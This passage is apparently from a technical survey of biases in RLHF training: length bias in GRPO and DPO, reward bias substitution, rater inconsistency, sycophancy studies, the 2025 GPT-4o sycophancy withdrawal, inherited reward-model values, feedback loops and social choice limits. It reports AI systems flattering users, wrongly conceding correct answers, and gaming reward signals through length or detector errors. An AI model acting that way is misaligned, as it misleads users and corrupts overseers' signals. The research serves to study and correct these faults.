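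Dividing the advantage by length tends to push training towards short right answers and long wrong ones. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001, so training penalises the longer answer a tenth as much per token. Among right answers, the shorter ones get stronger encouragement per token.

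When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign of developing reasoning skill. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of the growth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO, and its answers kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. They also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

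The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the score minus the group mean, and the code divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum permitted length. Including the answer's own score in the group mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor (7/8 in a group of eight), but the expected direction of the update is still correct. Dr. GRPO stopped the runaway growth in answer length and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks, while maintaining accuracy.

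The repair makes long answers add more noise, because an answer's contribution is now a sum over its tokens instead of an average. In a batch with one answer of 1,000 tokens and nine of 100, the long answer accounts for about 1% of the variance under GRPO and 53% under Dr. GRPO. This assumes that all advantages are the same size and that every token adds an equal amount of independent noise. Without division by the standard deviation, questions with widely spread scores can also dominate an update.

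Researchers disagree about how much the length division matters in practice. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, judge its effect under GRPO to be "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a much stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole answers. With the usual clip range, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for brief right answers dominates. In otherwise identical training runs, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made answers grow even under GSPO.

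### Rare but correct reasoning

Even an exact gradient can make a policy lose useful abilities. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a path through a tree of steps, some of which the pretrained model takes often and some rarely. In the paper's example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to tell which number is larger in some questions, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires arithmetic. The common path solves most questions of a given type, so its average advantage is higher than the rare path's.

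Bu and colleagues proved that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty all drive the rare path's probability towards zero in this model. The policy then fails on the questions that only the rare path can solve. Leaving out easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the rare path. The model is far simpler than a language model, and they do not claim that the theorem applies directly to large systems. If something similar happens in those systems, a health assistant could lose the line of reasoning needed to recognise an unusual cause of a common headache.

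### Why answers grow longer

Length can also increase because the reward favours it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using GRPO and a reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers to difficult requests, its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but the score is not corrected for length, so the judge's bias towards long answers may account for some of the gain. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose score is corrected for length, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

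Li and colleagues blame reward models that favour long answers. The version of GRPO in their paper does not divide by answer length, but they ran it with verl. A year earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that division in five codebases, including verl, so the division may also have contributed.

Their repair, GR³, leaves GRPO's formula alone and changes the reward. It multiplies each score by

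1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.33 for mathematics, so a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75 and one twice as long gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. If developers instead subtract a penalty for length, a policy can raise its reward by giving short wrong answers, and subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength Li and colleagues tested. After training with GR³, Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, and its score reached 92.8.

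Answers also get longer when an automatic checker supplies the reward, even though the checker doesn't reward length itself. Longer reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct result, so some of the growth is useful, but much of it appears not to be. On a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 57.1% using 11,079 tokens per answer, and the same model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% using 7,923.

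### The biases of DPO

DPO has no sampled advantages, but it has a length bias of its own. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )

averaged over the preference data, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each term inside the brackets is the reward that the policy implies for an answer. As Raheja and Pochhi explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards.

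The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 1 to the implied reward of a 1,000-token answer but only 0.1 to that of a 100-token answer. If raters' preferred answers tend to be longer, training can therefore easily reduce the loss by making long answers more likely in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that verbosity grows under both RLHF and DPO.

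A variant called SimPO drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. This division corrects a bias in SimPO because it is part of the definition of the implied reward. In GRPO, the reward comes from a separate source, and dividing by length distorts its gradient.

DPO can also overfit to a small number of comparisons. In the earlier example about herbal tea, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons, and the ideal policy gives that answer 88% of the time. But developers often collect only one comparison per prompt. If the rater happens to prefer the flattering answer, widening the gap always lowers the loss, however wide the gap gets, so the policy moves towards flattering every time. A variant called IPO prevents this by setting a target for the gap and penalising any departure from it.

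Because DPO trains on fixed data, it also gets no direct information about answers that the data do not cover. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that methods of this kind need data covering the answers of every possible policy. Methods that sample new answers during training, such as PPO, need data covering only the best policy's answers.

### Whether correcting a bias removes it

A better algorithm can remove an error in the estimator, as Dr. GRPO does by restoring the gradient of the reward it receives. But if that reward favours long or flattering answers, a more accurate gradient only makes the policy follow that preference more closely. Developers therefore also try to correct the reward, but Lamparth and colleagues found that this can replace one bias with another.

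One study trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for every token. It tested two penalty strengths and no penalty, with four runs of each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
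| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the answer lengths would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues propose that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. They call this reward bias substitution.

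Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out that a correction moved a bias instead of removing it. Their proof applies a single correction to the reward with four different starting policies. All four cases produce identical scores on the fixed set, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. After training, the correction removes the bias cleanly in one case, but in the others it shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to examine answers from policies trained with and without the correction, and measure other features as well as the one they meant to fix. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

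The experiment used one small model. It also subtracted a penalty, a method that performed badly in Li and colleagues' tests, so a gentler correction might have done less harm. GR³ kept answers short while scores rose, but Li and colleagues' main chat results are scores and lengths, which might not reveal a rise in unjustified confidence.

### Efficiency and ethics

The missing discount factor and tail-mass collapse concern the timing of actions within an episode, and neither depends on who is using the system. They usually slow learning or lower the score somewhat, so they mainly affect efficiency.

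GRPO's division by the standard deviation can affect people unequally. Suppose the health assistant gets seven out of eight answers right in English and four out of eight in Tagalog. The division raises an English question's weight from 44% to 66% of a Tagalog question's, which favours English speakers, whom the assistant already serves better. If it instead got four right in English and one right in Tagalog, the division would favour Tagalog speakers. Developers would need to compare success rates across groups to know which group the division favours.

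Extra length mostly wastes time and money, though a long wrong answer about medicine is also harder for a patient to check. Correcting the bias towards length carries a more direct ethical risk if the shorter answers leave out warnings or doubts. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although their measure of it did not change significantly in their own training experiment.

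## How do raters, reward models and environments bring bias in?

The algorithms described so far take the reward as given. In RLHF, bias can enter the reward through the raters or through the reward model trained on their choices. After release, the system's decisions can also change the data it learns from next.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO, turns raters' choices into scores. If two answers to a prompt have rewards r(y₁) and r(y₂), the probability that a rater chooses y₁ is

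exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose 100 raters compare the frank and flattering answers about herbal tea, and 60 choose the flattering one. Let d be the flattering answer's reward minus the frank answer's. The formula predicts that a share 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of raters will choose the flattering answer, and the slope of the training loss with respect to d is this share minus 0.6. At d = 0 the slope is −0.1, so training increases d until the predicted share reaches 0.6, at d = log(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

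As in the earlier DPO example, the best policy exaggerates the raters' preference. With a 50–50 reference model, it flatters 98% of the time at β = 0.1 and would match the raters' 60% preference for flattery only at β = 1.

### Who the raters are and what they can check

The raters can be a small group. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an early OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the training data. Most had a degree, and the top five provided about half of the data. Two raters agreed on a comparison 73% of the time. Developers now disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found little about how the companies select and train raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect their judgements.

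A rating may not even express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. A rater may have no view, or may form one on the spot from the wording of the task. Raters may also understand the task differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's experiments on two datasets, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would be unlikely to move the averages that far. But inconsistent raters may also hold different opinions from the rest, so excluding them may remove real views as well as noise.

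Working conditions might also affect ratings. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on raters' preferences as an open question, and some of the 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found the work repetitive. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress could shift what raters reward, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence for it. Averaging over many ratings would not remove a lasting shift in one direction.

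Raters also can't reliably reward accuracy they can't check. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers without internet access two answers to each, one that corrected the user and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

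Sharma and colleagues gave the same test to the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the agreeing answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

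### Sycophancy, from early tests to the GPT-4o withdrawal

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's views when accuracy or good judgement requires disagreement. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

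"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then used these features to predict which answer raters chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but others were present before it began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

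In April 2025 the problem reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on 25 April, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

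OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. The changes, which included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main reward scores the frank answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the frank answer's combined reward is 0.14 higher, and a policy with β = 0.1 and a 50–50 reference is frank 80% of the time. With equal weights, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.10 higher, and the policy flatters 73% of the time.

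The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. This was therefore a clear case of reward misspecification. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release.

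### How training amplifies agreement

Later experiments confirmed that people often like sycophantic answers. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

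*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when raters' preferences make a policy more sycophantic. The analysis assumes a perfectly fitted reward model and the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Under a strong KL penalty, the policy agrees with a user's false belief more often if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under a weaker penalty, the effect depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average.

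The two cases can have opposite results. Suppose the reference model corrects the user half the time, always with the same answer, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely answers that agree with the user. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is plainly dangerous, and they prefer it to the correction only 1% of the time. The average reward of the agreeing answers is then 0.28 below that of the correction. With a strong penalty, β = 10, agreement falls from 50% to 49.5%. With a weak penalty, β = 0.1, it rises to 87%, because training almost eliminates the dangerous answer and favours the other nine.

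Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's reply, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

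Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty on agreeing answers, the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the two-answer case above, subtracting 0.41 from the flattering answer's reward would return the policy to 50%. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. They did not test the penalty in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

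However, agreeing with the user is often right, so counting all agreement as sycophancy overstates how much the raters are at fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

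| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement mainly where the user was right. Chatbot Arena's users also strongly rewarded agreement where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even appropriate agreement could cause trouble if the reward model learns to reward agreement in general,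 but they did not train a model on the data to test this.

Among 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other preference datasets, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers gave more emotional validation than rejected ones, but found no difference in how often the two accepted the user's framing of the problem.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can bring the same bias back. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a language model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

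They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges that followed such instructions for 20 values. For comparison, they trained it with judges that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of judges and 36.9% with the second, a gap that had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. They had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

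Some sycophancy also arises after training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which already has associations between words. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each prompt, they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

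Llama-based models ranked words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave a higher rank to words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and a form of "Love" for the Gemma-based one. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included about four words of communion and two of agency for Llama-based models, compared with five and none for Gemma-based ones.

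The original language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore affects the final policy both through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a pretrained model's tendencies, and through the reward, which itself reflects tendencies from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues tested whether more preference data removes the gap by training their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In a second dataset, with samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mostly close it.

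That figure is not a general threshold, because reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a striking gap, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserved the original model's language abilities. The tests used one-word answers, so they are weak evidence of how far the bias would alter a page of medical advice. But when a developer chooses a base model only for its accuracy, the reward model still inherits some of the base model's values.

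### Whose opinions the reward reflects

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with human survey answers to see whose views the models represent. One source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from American opinion polls and the answers of 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income, religion and party. Another was PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models and their feedback.

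Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that Bradley–Terry uses. She then measured how far these percentages were from a group's answers. For ordered choices, the distance is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps they move. If a reward model gives 50% to "agree", 30% to "neutral" and 20% to "disagree", while a group's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%, then 30% of the total has to move two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

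Overall alignment with PRISM's respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. Part of that range may reflect the scale of the scores, since doubling every reward would change the percentages without changing which answer ranks first. The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The average correlation between the group rankings for different models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship.

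The models differed more on stereotypes. One test described a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asked who had probably planted the bomb. When the text gave no further evidence, the right answer was that nobody could tell, but one reward model, Beaver, never chose that kind of answer on the whole test. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. Instructions to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of these results date from 2024 and involve older models, so newer models may favour different groups. Developers can still use the method to check a reward model before they train a policy on it.

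### When decisions shape the next data

A system that learns from its own decisions in the world has a further problem, because those decisions determine what it can learn. A lending system, for example, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan.

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. Two groups of applicants both repay 90% of the time. The lender's records show 180 repayments from 200 loans to the first group, but only 15 from 20 loans to the second, and a result that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The estimated reward per loan is +0.5 for the first group and −0.25 for the second, so the system lends to the first group and refuses the second. A year later it has far more evidence about the first group but still has only 15 repayments from 20 loans for the second.

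If the system had overestimated the second group instead, it would have made the loans, and the resulting defaults would have corrected its estimate. Errors against a group can therefore last longer than errors in its favour. The remedy is to make some loans that the current estimate would rule out, and a fairness constraint on approval rates could also lead the lender to do this. If the lender approved 100 applicants from the second group and 90 repaid, its combined estimate would rise to 105 out of 120, or 87.5%, which is high enough for it to start lending to the group.

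But refusing people credit can also make them less likely to repay. If they turned to expensive credit and their true repayment rate fell to 78%, the same trial would bring the estimate to 93 out of 120, or 77.5%. The lender would keep refusing them on accurate evidence, even though its earlier refusals had helped lower their repayment rate.

Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) distinguish these two effects in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*. Behavioural feedback occurs when a policy learns from data that its earlier versions collected, as in the lender's missing repayments. Exogenous feedback occurs when the system changes the world outside the model its designers had in mind, as when refusal damages people's finances. Their own example is a news recommender that earns reward for clicks. Editors respond by writing more sensational headlines, which changes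 the supply of articles that the designers had assumed would stay the same.

Policing can combine both effects. If a system sends patrols wherever police have recorded the most offences, the patrols will record more offences there, even if the true rate is the same everywhere. Dividing recorded offences by hours of patrol would correct that error, but it would not account for residents who stop reporting crimes because they have come to distrust the police.

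Training chatbots on user ratings may create a similar loop. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that flattery from AI makes conversation with other people less satisfying. If so, users may come to reward flattery more, and their later ratings would then reflect the effects of earlier training.

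Whittlestone and colleagues warn that a system which keeps learning after release may change faster than people can follow. Lambert and colleagues propose that developers keep a "Reward Report", a running record of what a system optimises, whom it affects and how both change. They support the proposal with examples rather than measured harms. A record can't prevent a loop, but it could have shown the lender in the example that its estimate for the second group was still based on 20 loans.

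## What happens when people disagree about what is right?

A policy can misrepresent people's preferences even when it is trained on a reward model that records them exactly. Some of the distortion comes from the training objective, and some from the much older problem that no method of combining people's rankings has every property they might want.

### How training distorts a divided opinion

A user asks the health assistant whether to tell their grandmother that her illness is terminal. Suppose 51% of people prefer an answer that recommends telling her, and 49% prefer one that recommends silence. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores the first answer just 0.04 higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy that maximises reward alone will give the first answer every time.

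The KL penalty prevents this but adds a distortion of its own. Because the best policy reweights the reference model by exp(reward/β), the reference model's odds and the people's odds multiply when β = 1. If people prefer telling her by 70 to 30, and the reference model recommends it 90% of the time, the trained model's odds are

(90/10) × (70/30) = 21 to 1

or about 95% to 5%. If the reference model had recommended telling her only 10% of the time, the trained model would do so 21% of the time, and most users would get the minority's advice. The reward is the same in both cases. Only a reference model that gave the two answers equally often would preserve the 70–30 split.

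In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the reference model almost always gives one of the two answers and training virtually disregards preferences for the other. If the reference model recommended silence 99.9% of the time, the trained model would recommend telling her only about 0.2% of the time, despite 70% support for doing so. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance does not remove the bias.

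Raheja and Pochhi cite this work but attribute preference collapse to the absence of a KL penalty, whereas the original paper attributes it to the penalty itself. Training without a penalty does produce a one-sided policy, as the 51–49 case shows. Adding a penalty would address that problem but introduce preference collapse.

Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence but, as in the herbal-tea example, exaggerates the majority's lead. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds in people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model favours neither answer and β = 0.1, an 80–20 split among people becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the trained model's answers.

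### A penalty that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Their objective is

E[ r(y) − log π(y) ]

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The reference model no longer appears, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), so it preserves the 70–30 split. They call this preference matching, and they proved that no other penalty of this kind achieves it, apart from variants with extra terms that leave the best policy unchanged.

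The first attempt failed. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, stopped writing natural sentences, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish and the reference model normally keeps a policy from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that the reference model was reasonably likely to give, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They trained two models with PPO and measured how far each model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's preferences, with zero meaning a perfect match.

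| Measure | Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | Llama-2-7B, repaired | OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | OPT-1.3B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Entropy (higher is more varied) | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

These reductions of 29% and 41% are the largest in the paper; the best reductions at other settings of β ranged from 13% to 26%. The remaining mismatch is large. A policy that always gives one answer where the reward model is evenly divided scores 0.69 on this measure, and one that always gives an answer the reward model favours only 21% of the time scores 1.57. Answers also more than doubled in length and became less varied, although the bonus was meant to encourage variety.

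Preference matching also applies to individual answers, not to the opinions they express. Suppose there are two good ways to advise telling her and twenty to advise staying silent, and people prefer each of the two to each of the twenty by 70 to 30. A perfectly matched policy would advise telling her only 19% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in reward learning, where adding near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of others. One fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

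Later experiments have also used fairly small models, with mixed results. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into a term that rewards entropy (with strength α) and a term that keeps the policy close to the reference model (with strength β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model in the 90–10 example would recommend telling her 74% of the time instead of 95%. On Mistral-7B, their method produced more varied chat answers with less loss of quality than the usual method, sampling at a higher temperature. It worked best between the standard penalty and full proportionality, because quality fell as α approached 1.

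In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. Training was often unstable. At 2.8 billion parameters, no version trained with the bonus beat the model as it was before reinforcement learning, whereas training with a KL penalty stayed stable and effective. They ran each configuration only once. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes similar sensitivity in training for reasoning tasks, where a small bonus fails to preserve variety and a large one destabilises training. Neither study was designed to match a population's opinions, but both suggest that the repair would be hard to tune.

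### What a single ranking loses

A reward model's scores combine people's preferences into one ranking before any policy uses them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, explains how. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score if it can give every answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

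Suppose the assistant has a third option, to suggest asking the grandmother how much she wants to know. Of the people consulted, 60% rank the options tell, ask, silence, and 40% rank them ask, silence, tell. Since 60% prefer telling to either alternative, telling has a Borda score of 60%. Only 40% prefer asking to telling, but everyone prefers asking to silence, so asking scores 70%, the average of the two. Asking therefore earns the highest reward, although most people would rather tell her.

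Many people would welcome that result, because asking is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. But the result depends on which answers the comparison data included. If silence were not an option, telling her would win 60 to 40.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, with which modern social choice theory began according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), shows why some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

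- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda rule breaks the third condition. Deciding each pair by majority vote would satisfy it, but might not produce a ranking at all. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first ranks the options tell, ask, silence; the second ranks them ask, silence, tell; and the third ranks them silence, tell, ask. Two-thirds of people prefer telling to asking, two-thirds prefer asking to silence, and two-thirds prefer silence to telling. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give all three options the same score, so the scores would not show the clear majority on every pair.

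RLHF learns from a sample of people's opinions on a sample of questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends Arrow's result to this setting. It requires a method to respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and, given enough data, settle on a definite order for any two options unless the population is evenly split on them. No method can meet all three conditions when questions have three or more possible outcomes and the method may output any combination of rankings. With only two outcomes, majority voting respects unanimity and comes close to maximising the average share of people who agree with the decisions.

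Developers must therefore choose which condition to give up. Many reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model, which treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. In the 60–40 example, that would rank telling her first. Halpern and colleagues also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores and looks for the policy whose answers do best in pairwise comparisons against the strongest rival policy. In the three-way cycle, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. When one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer, even if it wins each comparison with only 51% of the votes.

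### Rewards that overrule everyone

If everyone prefers one answer to another, Bradley–Terry training gives the preferred answer a higher score, as long as each answer's score can be set independently. In practice, one set of parameters produces all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that the preferred answer may then not score higher if each score is a weighted sum of the answer's features (a linear reward).

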